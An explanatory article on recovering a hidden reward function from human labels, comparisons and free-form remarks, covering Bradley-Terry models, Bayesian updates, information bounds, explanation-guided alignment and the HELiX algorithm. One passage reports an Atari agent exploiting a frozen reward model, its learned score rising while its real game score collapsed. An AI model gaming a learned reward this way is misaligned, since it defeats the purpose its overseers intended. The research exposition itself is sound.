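# Inferring a Hidden Reward Function from Natural-Language Feedback or In-Context Examples

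## What does it mean to infer a hidden reward?

Reward inference is the problem of working out how a person scores behaviour when they have not written down the scoring rule. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, a number that grades what it did. Someone has to supply the rule that produces this number, but for many tasks people know what they want and still cannot write the rule.

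*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new employee who wants an agent to negotiate her salary. She wants the agent to be "versatile", because she hopes to stay on good terms with the company. She can sort transcripts of past negotiations into good and bad, but she can't write a formula that would sort the next thousand. The formula would have to specify how many repeated offers are too many, and whether a late concession makes up for an early refusal. The usual alternative is to collect enough labelled examples to fit a scoring rule, but according to the paper, this is expensive and has to start over for each new user.

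Showing the agent what to do is not always possible either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies. A person cannot steer such a robot through the right movements but can still judge the movements it makes. The person can then teach the agent only by judging its behaviour, through labels, comparisons or remarks. Researchers hope that a language model, a network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can recover the rule from very few of these judgements.

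### The reward function and its weights

A state is the situation at one moment, which in the negotiation is all the offers so far. An action is what the agent does next, such as proposing a figure or accepting one. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting record of states and actions, here one whole negotiation. A reward function takes a state and an action and returns a number. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat, where the state is the room temperature and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

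The thermostat's rule fits on one line. For less tidy cases a common simplification is the linear reward, which Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, used to study how people teach by sending chat messages:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of features of the action a in the state s, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The list w holds one weight per feature, and the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up". Suppose the employee's idea of versatility depended on two features, repeating an earlier offer (weight −2) and closing a deal (weight +3). A negotiation with one repeated offer and a deal totals 1. One with four repeats and a deal totals −5, and one with no repeats and no deal totals 0.

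In this form, the hidden part of the reward is the weights w. Only the teacher knows them, so the learner infers the reward by estimating them. The drawback is that somebody must choose the features beforehand. If the employee also cares about courtesy and no feature measures it, no choice of w will be right.

Sumers and colleagues treat the estimate as a belief that changes as feedback arrives. The prior describes how plausible each possible value of the weights w is before a given piece of feedback. The posterior is the updated belief, which becomes the prior for the next piece. They represent both as bell curves, where the centre is the best guess and the variance measures the uncertainty.

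Suppose the learner's belief about the weight on repeated offers starts at 0 with a variance of 4, so that repetition might be good or bad. The employee complains about a repeated offer, and the learner reads the complaint as a score of −3, with a noise variance of 4 because remarks are imprecise. The posterior centre moves to −1.5, halfway between the prior centre and the score, and the variance drops to 2. A second complaint of equal force moves the centre to −2, the true weight. With a more confident prior, say a variance of 1, the first complaint would have moved the centre only to −0.6. A learner whose prior was already centred at −2 would have been right before the employee complained. Nobody could distinguish that learner from the one that needed two complaints by looking only at the final estimate. Much of the dispute over language models as reward learners concerns this difficulty,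 because a language model starts with a strong prior.

Inferring a reward always requires some prior, because behaviour alone never singles out one reward function, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person might do.

### Fitting a supervised reward model

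A supervised reward model is a network trained by adjusting its weights until its outputs match a set of human judgements, usually yes/no labels or comparisons.

With yes/no labels, the network takes a negotiation as input and outputs a score z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts the score into a probability that the person would say yes. The training penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label the person chose. If the network predicts yes with 90% probability, the penalty is 0.11 if the label is yes and 2.30 if it is no, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. With only three labels, a network can match all of them perfectly in a huge number of ways, most of which give the wrong prediction for a fourth negotiation.

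Comparisons ask less of the person. She says which of two negotiations she prefers and never has to put a figure on either. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. To turn them into a reward, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for extracting scores from paired choices:

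P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two trajectories. If A is the negotiation that totals 1 (one repeat and a deal) and B is the one that totals 0 (no repeats, no deal), the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the model predicts that the employee will pick A in about 1 / 1.37, or 73%, of such comparisons. The prediction is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

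As with labels, the network is fitted by minimizing a penalty, which for each comparison is −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). The penalty shrinks as the network scores the chosen item further above the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Lambert notes that only the differences matter, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. A raw score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* instead recommends checking accuracy on comparisons left out of training, calibration (whether people choose the favourite 73% of the time when the model predicts 73%), and the behaviour of an agent trained on the scores.

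The formula also assumes that people often make mistakes when two options are close and almost never when they are far apart, which underestimates the errors of tired raters. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability of choosing the better option never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. A further constant, written as β in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, sets how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person becomes nearly certain to choose the better option. Since β multiplies the reward inside the formula, we cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has strong preferences but chooses unreliably or has mild preferences and chooses reliably.

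### Inferring a reward from a prompt

Labels and comparisons convey little information about what a person wants. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed that people also give feedback in natural language. This was part of an agenda to learn from the user what to achieve, then use reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. They observe that telling a machine you would like coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight several days running while it watches. At the time, their suggestion depended on translating ordinary sentences into the rigid format that a reward model trains on.

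Large language models can avoid that step through in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the ability to pick up new patterns from examples in the prompt, with no update to the model's weights. If the prompt contains three labelled negotiations and a fourth without a label, the model will usually continue the pattern. Written instructions work too, and *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) counts instruction following as part of the same family of abilities.

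Why in-context learning works is still largely unknown. Dherin and colleagues show that, for a transformer block, processing a prompt is mathematically equivalent to processing the same input without the prompt but with slightly altered weights. The stored weights don't change, but the computation is the same as if they had. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents in-context learning more modestly, as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). Its example is that if the training text contained no Inuktitut, no prompt will make the model translate it well. Both descriptions can be true, but the difference in emphasis matters for reward inference. If prompts mostly activate existing knowledge, three examples of versatile bargaining will work well when the training text contained many discussions of versatility, but three examples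 may work badly for a preference that nobody has written about.

A prompted reward model puts this ability to use as a judge. Kwon and colleagues assemble the prompt from four pieces of text:

- a description of the task
- the user's objective, given as examples or as a short description
- an account of what the agent just did
- a question asking whether that behaviour meets the objective

The language model outputs a yes or a no, code converts the answer to 1 or 0, and the agent trains on that number as it would on any other reward. For a different user, only the second piece of the prompt has to change. Chatbot evaluation uses the same idea under the name "LLM-as-a-judge", where the model reads two answers and picks the better one. Lambert reports that prompted judges and similar methods tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks designed for reward models. However, those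 reward models are usually trained on a great many comparisons, and the employee has only three transcripts.

The result of inference can be a series of verdicts from a language model, an estimate of the weights w (as in the work of Sumers and colleagues), or a set of written rules or a short program, such as "subtract 2 for each repeated offer and add 3 for a deal". Verdicts require no list of features, but each one requires a call to the language model, and the reasons behind it are hidden. Weights are easy to inspect and to update by a known formula, provided the features are the right ones. Anyone can read written rules and run them as code with little compute, but even a clear rule may disagree with the person's own judgements, so rules need the same testing as verdicts and weights.

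### Measuring success against a known answer

Labelling accuracy is the share of cases in which the inferred reward agrees with the hidden one. Agent accuracy is the share of cases in which an agent trained on the inferred reward behaves correctly according to the hidden reward. The two often rise and fall together.

Labelling accuracy and agent performance can also differ widely. Suppose the correct label is "no" for 70 of every 100 negotiations. A reward model that always outputs "no" is 70% accurate, but the agent learns nothing from it because it receives the same reward whatever it does. Kwon and colleagues saw something similar with the versatile style, where a supervised model labelled about as accurately as the prompted one but trained a clearly worse agent. Agents can also do better than the labelling accuracy suggests. In a set of simple two-player games, their prompted model labelled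 61% of cases correctly on average while the agents reached 88%, because several outcomes could count as right and an agent had to find only one.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the general problem arises because the reward model is fitted to make good predictions about trajectories, but the agent uses it as a target. As it seeks reward, the agent will reach behaviour that no label covered. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept scoring higher according to that model while its real game score collapsed. They add that even with a perfect reward, an agent may still explore too little and settle on poor behaviour.

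Both measures require knowing the true reward, which nobody knows for a real user. Experimenters therefore choose a scoring rule themselves, hide it from the learner, generate feedback that fits it, and compare the learner's result with the rule at the end. Kwon and colleagues defined "versatile" in their negotiation tests as never making the same proposal twice, and used the definition only for evaluation. Christiano and colleagues withheld the built-in scores of games and simulated robots from the learner, and ran some of their experiments with a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues point out that a simulated judge gives a definite answer and responds instantly, so researchers can run many more trials.

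The method has weaknesses that affect nearly every result in this field. A simulated judge is too consistent. When Lee and colleagues made theirs err in 10% of comparisons, two leading preference-learning methods often performed poorly, though both had done fairly well when the judge made no errors. An invented rule is also likely to be simpler than what a person means. For example, few people who ask for a versatile negotiator mean only that it should never repeat itself. Sometimes the reward is not fully hidden. In the teaching game of Sumers and colleagues, the human learners saw their running score, which gave them some information about the reward that the artificial learners never got. Kwon and colleagues kept their definitions out of the prompt, but the question at the end of it still named the style, and words such as "stubborn" appear many times in a language model's training data.

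## How much can one example or one explanation reveal about a reward?

In the Ultimatum Game, which Kwon and colleagues used to test a language model, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Suppose the responder rejects any offer below t percent of the money, where t is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the learner has to find t. Because the hidden reward depends only on t, we can calculate how much each label or sentence reveals about it.

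Information is measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one threshold out of 100 equally likely ones takes log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. A label ("accepted" or "rejected") carries at most one bit. Six labels can therefore distinguish at most 2^6 = 64 thresholds, so the learner needs seven to be sure of identifying the right one out of 100.

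Seven labels are enough only if each offer splits the remaining range roughly in half. If the responder's threshold t is 30%, the learner might first offer 50%, which she accepts, so t is at most 50%. It then offers 25%, which she rejects, so t is between 26% and 50%. Offers of 38%, 31%, 28%, 29% and 30% finish the search. A user who supplies a few past cases has not chosen them to halve the range.

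### Labels on random offers

Suppose instead that the offers are random, with every share equally likely. After n labels, the learner knows only that t lies between the highest rejected offer and the lowest accepted one.

To find the expected width of this interval, treat shares as numbers between 0 and 1 and look first at the part below t. It is wider than x only if none of the n offers landed within a distance x below t, which has probability (1 − x)^n. Integrating this probability from x = 0 to x = t gives the average width of the lower part, (1 − (1−t)^(n+1)) / (n+1). The same argument for the upper part gives (1 − t^(n+1)) / (n+1), and the total is:

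expected width = (2 − t^(n+1) − (1−t)^(n+1)) / (n+1)

At t = 0.3, one label on a random offer leaves an interval of about 71 percentage points undecided on average. The responder rejects the offer 30% of the time, which leaves 85 points on average, and accepts it 70% of the time, which leaves 65. Three labels leave about 44 points and ten leave about 18. For large n the width is close to 2/(n+1), so narrowing the interval to one point takes about 200 random labels, whereas seven well-chosen labels are enough. Most of the 200 add nothing, because a label helps only if its offer lands inside the remaining interval. Once the interval has shrunk to 18 points, for example, the next random offer has only an 18% chance of landing there.

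A strong prior reduces the number of labels needed here too. A learner who already believes that the threshold lies between 21% and 40% has 20 candidates left, or 4.3 bits of uncertainty, and needs five well-chosen labels instead of seven.

### What a sentence adds

If the responder says "I won't take less than 30%", she supplies all 6.6 bits. A vague sentence supplies much less. Suppose she rejects an offer of 20% and says "that was unfair". Taken literally, the remark means that 20% is too low, which the rejection already showed. The thresholds from 21% to 100% all remain possible, so the rejection and the remark together supply log2(100/80), or about 0.3 bits.

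The remark may still help by suggesting that she objected to the split and not, say, to the proposer's manners. A reader who knows how people talk about fairness might also guess a threshold between 30% and 50%, but that guess would come mostly from the reader's prior.

### When several rewards fit the same behaviour

So far the learner has known that the rule is a threshold on the share. Without that knowledge, even unlimited labels may not identify the rule. If every offer divides $10, "at least 30%" and "at least $3" always predict the same label. An offer of $20 out of $100 would separate them, because it meets only the second threshold. The problem of several reward functions fitting the same data is called reward ambiguity.

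In 2023, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, illustrated it with a self-driving car that learns from recorded trips. In the recordings, the driver always stops when a person is crossing the street with dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. At least four rewards fit:

- stop for pedestrians, whether or not there are dogs
- stop for pedestrians who have dogs with them
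- stop for pedestrians or dogs
- stop for any object, including leaves and plastic bags

The car is meant to be rewarded for stopping when it meets a pedestrian or a dog. If it learns to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it will behave perfectly on the recorded streets, where the two always appear together, but it may later drive into a stray dog. More trips through the same area are unlikely to help, and staging an encounter with a lone dog or pedestrian could be dangerous.

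Mahmud and colleagues measure reward ambiguity by the size of the set of rewards that fit the data. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the size is the number that fit, which is four for the rewards above and 80 for the thresholds left after the rejected 20% offer. If each reward is a list of continuous weights, the size is the set's volume.

### Checking the reasons behind a reward

Their method, REVEALE, reduces the ambiguity by showing a tester the reasons behind a learned reward. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability of each reward function from ranked pairs of trajectories. It then takes the most probable function and shows the reward it gives in a recorded situation, along with a number for each feature that measures how strongly the feature affects that reward. The explanation consists of these numbers rather than sentences. The learner produces it,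 and the tester only judges it.

If the tester disapproves, the program shows the explanation for another plausible reward function, and the tester picks the explanation closer to the right reasoning. For linear rewards, the program then rules out every reward function that conflicts with this choice. The cycle repeats until the tester approves all the explanations.

In the driving example, the tester can ask about a dog accompanied by a person, which the recordings contain. If the car has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, the explanation will show a low weight on "dogs", and the tester can spot the mistake even though no recording shows a dog alone.

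Mahmud and colleagues work out how much an explanation helps when the reward is linear, w · φ(s). One type of explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes as each feature changes, which for a linear reward is w. A tester who supplies one exact gradient therefore removes all the ambiguity, just as the responder did by naming her threshold. But a tester who can do this could have written the reward function directly.

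It is more realistic to ask the tester to rank two explanations. If the explanations are random, each ranking halves the volume of possible weights on average, so removing x% of the volume takes this many rankings:

k = log2(1 / (1 − x/100))

Removing 99% takes log2(100), or about 6.6, the same as for the threshold, because a ranking is also a choice between two answers and carries at most one bit. Ranked explanations can still be more useful than further labels because they give information about features that the recordings cannot separate. Mahmud and colleagues caution that real explanations may not be random in the way the formula requires.

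A saliency map, another type of explanation, gives the size of each feature's effect on the reward but not its sign. Each weight could be positive or negative, so even one exact map can leave 2^d possible rewards for d weights, or 32 for five weights.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on five small simulated tasks whose training data left out something important. In LavaLand, the training data contained no lava. In WaterWorld, the water was always in the same places, so the penalty could have been for the water or for the location. The learner's predictions stopped improving at 128 trajectories for the linear rewards and 1,024 for the non-linear ones. The researchers then added 64 ranked pairs of explanations in the linear tasks and 256 in the non-linear ones (AVNav and CoinRush). The table gives the average reward in new test environments, over 60 random seeds.

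| Task | Ranked trajectories only | With ranked gradients | With ranked saliency maps | Agent given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav (route planning) | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With ranked gradients, the agent achieved the best possible result, or very near it, in four tasks, and closed about two thirds of the gap in AVNav. In DogWalk, it did much worse with saliency maps than with no explanations. The maps showed that dogs were important but not whether stopping for them was good or bad.

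The learner with explanations received extra judgements, so the two learners did not have the same data. Still, the baseline had stopped improving with more trajectories, so another 64 or 256 would probably not have let it catch up. The larger limitation is that the tester has to recognise the right reasons, and the mathematical results assume the tester never makes a mistake.

### A theory of language feedback

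*Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures what feedback reveals by the hypotheses it rules out, because a remark such as "that was unfair" does not come with a number for each feature. A hypothesis, written η, is a text that determines the reward of every action and the feedback the action would receive. An example is "She rejects anything below 30% and complains when she does."

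At each step, the agent takes an action a and receives some feedback o in words. It also earns a reward between 0 and 1, but never sees it. Xu and colleagues judge the agent by its regret, the total reward it loses over T steps by not taking the best action every time. They assume that:

- the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers
- the agent can work out from any hypothesis what reward each action would earn
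- the agent has a verifier, which outputs a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that hypothesis η is consistent with feedback o on action a
- the feedback is unbiased, meaning that no hypothesis has a lower expected loss than the true one

The agent only has to judge whether a remark fits a hypothesis, not predict what the person will say, and a language model could make that judgment from a prompt. If the responder rejects an offer of 20% and says "I won't take less than 30%", the loss is 0 for the threshold of 30% and positive for the other 99 thresholds. If she says "that was unfair", the loss is 0 for all 80 thresholds above 20%.

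To measure how hard a problem is, Xu and colleagues ask how often the agent can still be wrong about a reward after hearing feedback on its earlier actions. Suppose η′ is true and the agent considers η instead. Let e(a) be the expected verifier loss of η on action a, minus the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis achieves there. A small e(a) means that feedback on a hardly distinguishes η from η′. An action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a1, …, an if the following holds for every pair of hypotheses:

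if e(a1) + … + e(an) ≤ ε², then |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

An action a is dependent on earlier actions if any two hypotheses that the earlier feedback could not distinguish also give nearly the same reward for a. The transfer eluder dimension, dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε), where H is the set of all hypotheses, is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action is dependent on the ones before it, for some tolerance of at least ε. The ordinary eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in 2013, has the same form but compares hypotheses by their rewards for past actions instead of by past feedback.

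For the threshold, let the reward be 1 if the responder accepts and 0 if she rejects. With labels alone, the dimension is 99, because if the agent offers 1%, then 2%, then 3% and so on, the next answer is in doubt until the offer reaches 100%. This is much larger than the seven labels of the halving search because the dimension describes the worst order of actions rather than the best. If every reply states the threshold, the dimension is 1.

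### A worked example

Xu and colleagues use a maths problem to show the effect of feedback. Its solution has L steps, each chosen from a set S, and the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. A four-digit combination lock has the same structure, with L = 4 and ten choices per step. The table compares four kinds of feedback, and its last column gives the most attempts a sensible guesser would need to open the lock, including the successful one.

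| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Transfer eluder dimension | Attempts for the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is wrong | O(\|S\|^L) | 10,000 |
| The position of the first mistake | O(\|S\| L) | 37 |
| The first mistake and its correction | O(L) | 5 |
| The full solution | O(1) | 2 |

The notation O(·) gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors. If the guesser learns only that an attempt is wrong, it may have to try every combination. If it learns where the first mistake is, it can settle one digit at a time, with at most nine failures per digit, or 36 for four digits. If it receives a correction after each failure, it settles at least one digit each time.

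The figure of 10,000 depends on an unusually uninformative reward. If the reward were the number of correct digits, the guesser could also work on one digit at a time, and would open the lock in fewer than 40 attempts without any words. The position of the first mistake is also just a number. So the example shows that detailed feedback is valuable, and language is one convenient way to give it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, apply the same theory to critiques of a language model's solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on reasoning problems with right/wrong rewards until it stopped improving. It still failed about 29% of the training questions on all four attempts. When they told it that its solution was incorrect and asked for a revision, it solved 7.05% of those questions. When they also gave it the correct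 final answer, it solved 6.88%, so knowing the answer did not help it find the steps. With a step-by-step critique, it solved 55.37%.

The order roughly matches the theory, but a language model wrote the step-by-step critiques, and some of the gain may come from its knowledge of the problems. The questions also have known answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about private preferences.

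### The algorithm and its guarantee

Xu and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called HELiX. After each piece of feedback, HELiX does the following:

1. It discards every hypothesis whose average verifier loss is too far above the lowest one.
2. It checks whether some action is the best one under all the remaining hypotheses, and takes it if so.
3. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis.

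Taking the most promising hypothesis seriously is a standard way to explore. Either the action earns a high reward, or the feedback helps to rule the hypothesis out. Xu and colleagues prove that the regret satisfies:

Regret(T) ≤ Õ( T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim_TE )

N is roughly the number of hypotheses the verifier can tell apart, and the tilde means the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Since the bound grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step approaches zero, though halving the average takes 16 times as many steps. If the verifier loss has more structure, as squared error does, T^(3/4) improves to √T and halving the average takes only four times as many steps. The number of hypotheses matters little, since going from 100 to a million raises the factor (log N)^(1/4) by only about a third.

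An agent can have low regret without finding the hidden reward. In the threshold game, the responder accepts 100% of the money under all 100 hypotheses. So after a random first offer, HELiX would offer her everything at every step, with no further regret, and might never learn the threshold. An agent that had to keep some of the money for itself would need to learn more about the threshold.

The guarantee also weakens if the assumptions hold only approximately. If the true hypothesis can have an expected loss up to Δ above the minimum, the bound gains an error of order √Δ per step. If the agent's estimates of the rewards under a hypothesis are off by up to δ, the bound gains an error of order δ per step. These errors do not shrink with time, so an agent that systematically misreads the feedback can keep losing reward indefinitely.

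The practical version of HELiX prompts a language model for a few hypotheses, then has it score the actions under each one. Xu and colleagues checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found that the true hypothesis was among the candidates at about 96% of steps. This is encouraging, but Battleship has fixed and well-known rules. A person's private standard may never appear among the model's hypotheses, in which case the proof does not apply.

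### When feedback is reward-informative

Xu and colleagues call feedback reward-informative if there is a constant C > 0 such that, for the true hypothesis η, any other hypothesis η′ and any action a:

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C · (expected loss of η′ on a − lowest expected loss on a)

Feedback on an action must count against any hypothesis that gives the wrong reward for that action. A later version of the paper uses the word "discriminative" for this condition. If the condition holds and the loss is scaled by C, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension. By this measure, learning from the feedback is no harder than learning from the reward itself, though not necessarily easier.

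"That was unfair" is reward-informative if the responder says it exactly when she rejects an offer, but it then gives the agent no more information than the accept/reject label. Now suppose she says it about every offer below 50% but still accepts anything from 30%, and the agent hears only her remarks. She calls offers of 35% and 25% unfair, although she accepts the first and rejects the second. The remark fits a threshold of 30% as well as one of 40%, so it is not reward-informative, and the agent could not tell the two thresholds apart however often it heard the remark.

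Without the condition, the outcome depends on what the feedback contains. Random text makes the transfer eluder dimension infinite, and the agent cannot learn. "Just offer me half" doesn't determine the threshold, which could be any value up to 50, but it gives the agent an offer that she will accept. Feedback that reveals only the best action can make the dimension arbitrarily large even though the task is easy. Xu and colleagues included the second step of HELiX for such cases, so that the agent stops exploring once it has identified the best action.

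They also classify preference comparisons and expert demonstrations as not discriminative in general. A comparison shows which of two actions has the higher reward but not how high either reward is, and a demonstration shows a good action but not how bad the others are. An agent may still learn to act well from either, but there is no guarantee that this is no harder than learning from the reward itself.

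The theory assumes a verifier is available, and it counts the agent's attempts but not the text from which a language model learned what people mean by "unfair". A supervised reward model trained from scratch on accepted and rejected offers has no verifier, so it could not use the remark.

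## How is a reward recovered from free-form remarks and instructions?

A learner can use a remark such as "that was unfair" only if it can link the words to features of the reward. Sumers and colleagues show how this can work in a teaching game where the reward is simple but teachers may write whatever they like. The learner has eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points each. Each corner holds five objects, and the learner has time to visit only one corner. The learner sees coloured shapes, while the teacher also sees what each object is worth. Colour determines whether an object is good or bad, and shape determines by how much. Pink squares, for example, might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. Three colours and three shapes make nine types of object, so the hidden reward has nine weights.

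### Finding what a remark is about

After each round, the teacher sends the learner chat messages. Sumers and colleagues sort them into three forms. Evaluative feedback praises or criticises what the learner did, imperative feedback names something it should have done, and descriptive feedback says which features are good or bad. The form determines which objects the remark is about:

| Remark | Form | Objects concerned | Sentiment |
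|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | Those the learner just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | Those in the top left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Descriptive | Blue squares | +13 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow objects | −16 |

A remark's sentiment is a number that measures how favourable the remark is to the objects it refers to. "Top left would have been better" is a complaint, but its sentiment is positive because it favours the objects in the top left, which the learner failed to collect.

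The artificial learner splits each message at the punctuation marks and handles each part separately. A small classifier, trained on 685 remarks that the researchers labelled by hand, picks the form of each part. VADER, a program for scoring the sentiment of social media posts, gives the part a score between −1 and 1, which the learner multiplies by 30. To find the objects, the learner searches the text for words that refer to corners, shapes and colours, using a list of synonyms so that "magenta" counts as pink.

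The result is a list f with one entry per type of object, scaled so that the entries add up to 1. For "pink squares are good", f is 1 for pink squares and 0 for everything else. If the learner has just collected equal numbers of pink squares and pink circles and the teacher says "good job", f is ½ for each.

### Updating the weights

The learner assumes that the sentiment ζ equals the average weight of the objects concerned, plus some noise:

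ζ = f · w + noise

Estimating w from pairs of f and ζ is linear regression. Sumers and colleagues do it by Bayesian updating, as in the salary example, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 25 for each weight. This puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of points in the game. The noise has a variance of 0.5. If μ is the list of means and Σ is the table of variances and covariances, one remark changes them as follows:

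k = Σf / (f · Σf + 0.5)

new μ = μ + k (ζ − f · μ)

new Σ = Σ − k (Σf)ᵀ

The difference ζ − f · μ is how far the sentiment was from what the learner expected. The list k determines how much of that difference goes to each weight, with more going to uncertain weights.

Suppose the teacher's first remark is "pink squares are good", with a sentiment of 15. The remark involves only one weight, so k is 25 / 25.5, or 0.98. The weight for pink squares moves from 0 to 14.7, and its variance falls from 25 to 0.49. The other eight weights don't change.

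If the first remark is instead "good job", after the equal mix of squares and circles, f · Σf is 12.5 and k is 12.5 / 13, or 0.96, for both types. Both weights move to 14.4, but each still has a variance of about 13. The learner is now fairly sure of their average, which has a variance of only 0.48, but the squares might be excellent and the circles poor, or the reverse. The formulas store this as a negative covariance, so a later remark about one type also changes the other. If the teacher then gives the circles faint praise, with a sentiment of 5, the estimate for circles drops to 5.3 and the estimate for squares rises to 22.8. (Sentiments are not points, so an estimate can exceed 10. The learner only needs the signs and relative sizes of the weights to choose well.)

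Taking praise literally can also teach the learner something false. If it collected three pink squares and one harmful yellow circle before hearing "good job", f would be ¾ for pink squares and ¼ for yellow circles, and the yellow circle would get a weight of 5.8. The learner needs further remarks to correct this.

### What teachers leave unsaid

People often say less than they mean. A teacher who writes only "pink circles" probably means that pink circles are good, but VADER finds no sentiment in the phrase and outputs 0. A learner that treats this score as the reward will become confident that pink circles are worth nothing.

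Sumers and colleagues therefore built a second, "pragmatic" version of the learner, named after the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners infer what speakers mean from what they say. It makes two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that a remark with neutral sentiment is favourable, so the learner scores it 15. The second is that teachers mention what matters, so after each remark the learner makes a second update, with a sentiment of −30, to all the features the teacher didn't mention. A learner that hears only about pink squares gradually learns to avoid everything else.

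To collect natural remarks, the researchers had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds each. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. Another 148 people then each taught one of three artificial learners. The third was a small neural network trained on the human pairs' remarks to predict the weights directly. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten rounds. The table also gives each learner's score when it received the human pairs' recorded messages instead of live teaching.

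| Learner | Recorded messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did nearly as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. It beat the literal learner by nearly the same margin on recorded messages as with live teachers. Both learners received identical recorded messages, so the extra points on those messages came entirely from the two assumptions. These assumptions are a kind of prior knowledge about speakers rather than rewards. They suit this game especially well because a player can visit only one corner and needs to know the best objects, not the value of every type. The researchers chose the value of −30 by trying several. A teacher who left out something good because it seemed obvious would mislead this learner badly.

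The network had to learn such habits from little data. After balancing good and bad rounds, the researchers had 388 rounds from 98 teachers, which they multiplied by swapping the colours and shapes in both the objects and the messages. The network learned to link praise to the objects collected and words such as "pink" to the right weights. Given only descriptive remarks from many teachers, it scored 53.2, against 40.6 for the literal learner. But it mishandled negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad", which were rare in the training data. A present-day language model would have no trouble with these, since it was trained on a vast number of similar sentences. The network also did worse with a single teacher than with many, perhaps because one person's unusual style could mislead it.

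### A request that also reveals a preference

Many requests don't mention the reward. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The agent could book that flight without learning anything else, but it needs to know why she wanted it before it can book her next trip unaided.

A common approach is to map the words to an action and then infer the reward from that action by inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a user asks for "the JetBlue flight," and it is also the most expensive on offer. This method can't distinguish a preference for JetBlue from a preference for expensive flights. Lin and colleagues also use her choice of words. Because she could have said "the expensive flight," her saying "JetBlue" is evidence that she likes the airline.

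They start from a model of the speaker. Given the weights w and the flights on offer, it gives the probability that she will say u:

P_speaker(u | w, flights) = α · P_action(u | w, flights) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

P_action covers words that lead the listener to the right flight. To calculate it, the model finds the best flight under w and asks which phrases would make a listener pick that flight. P_reward covers words that describe her general tastes, whatever flights are on offer. The number α, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about the present booking compared with future ones. The listener then applies Bayes' rule:

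P_listener(w | u, flights) ∝ P_speaker(u | w, flights) · P(w)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener favours weights under which the speaker would probably have used those words.

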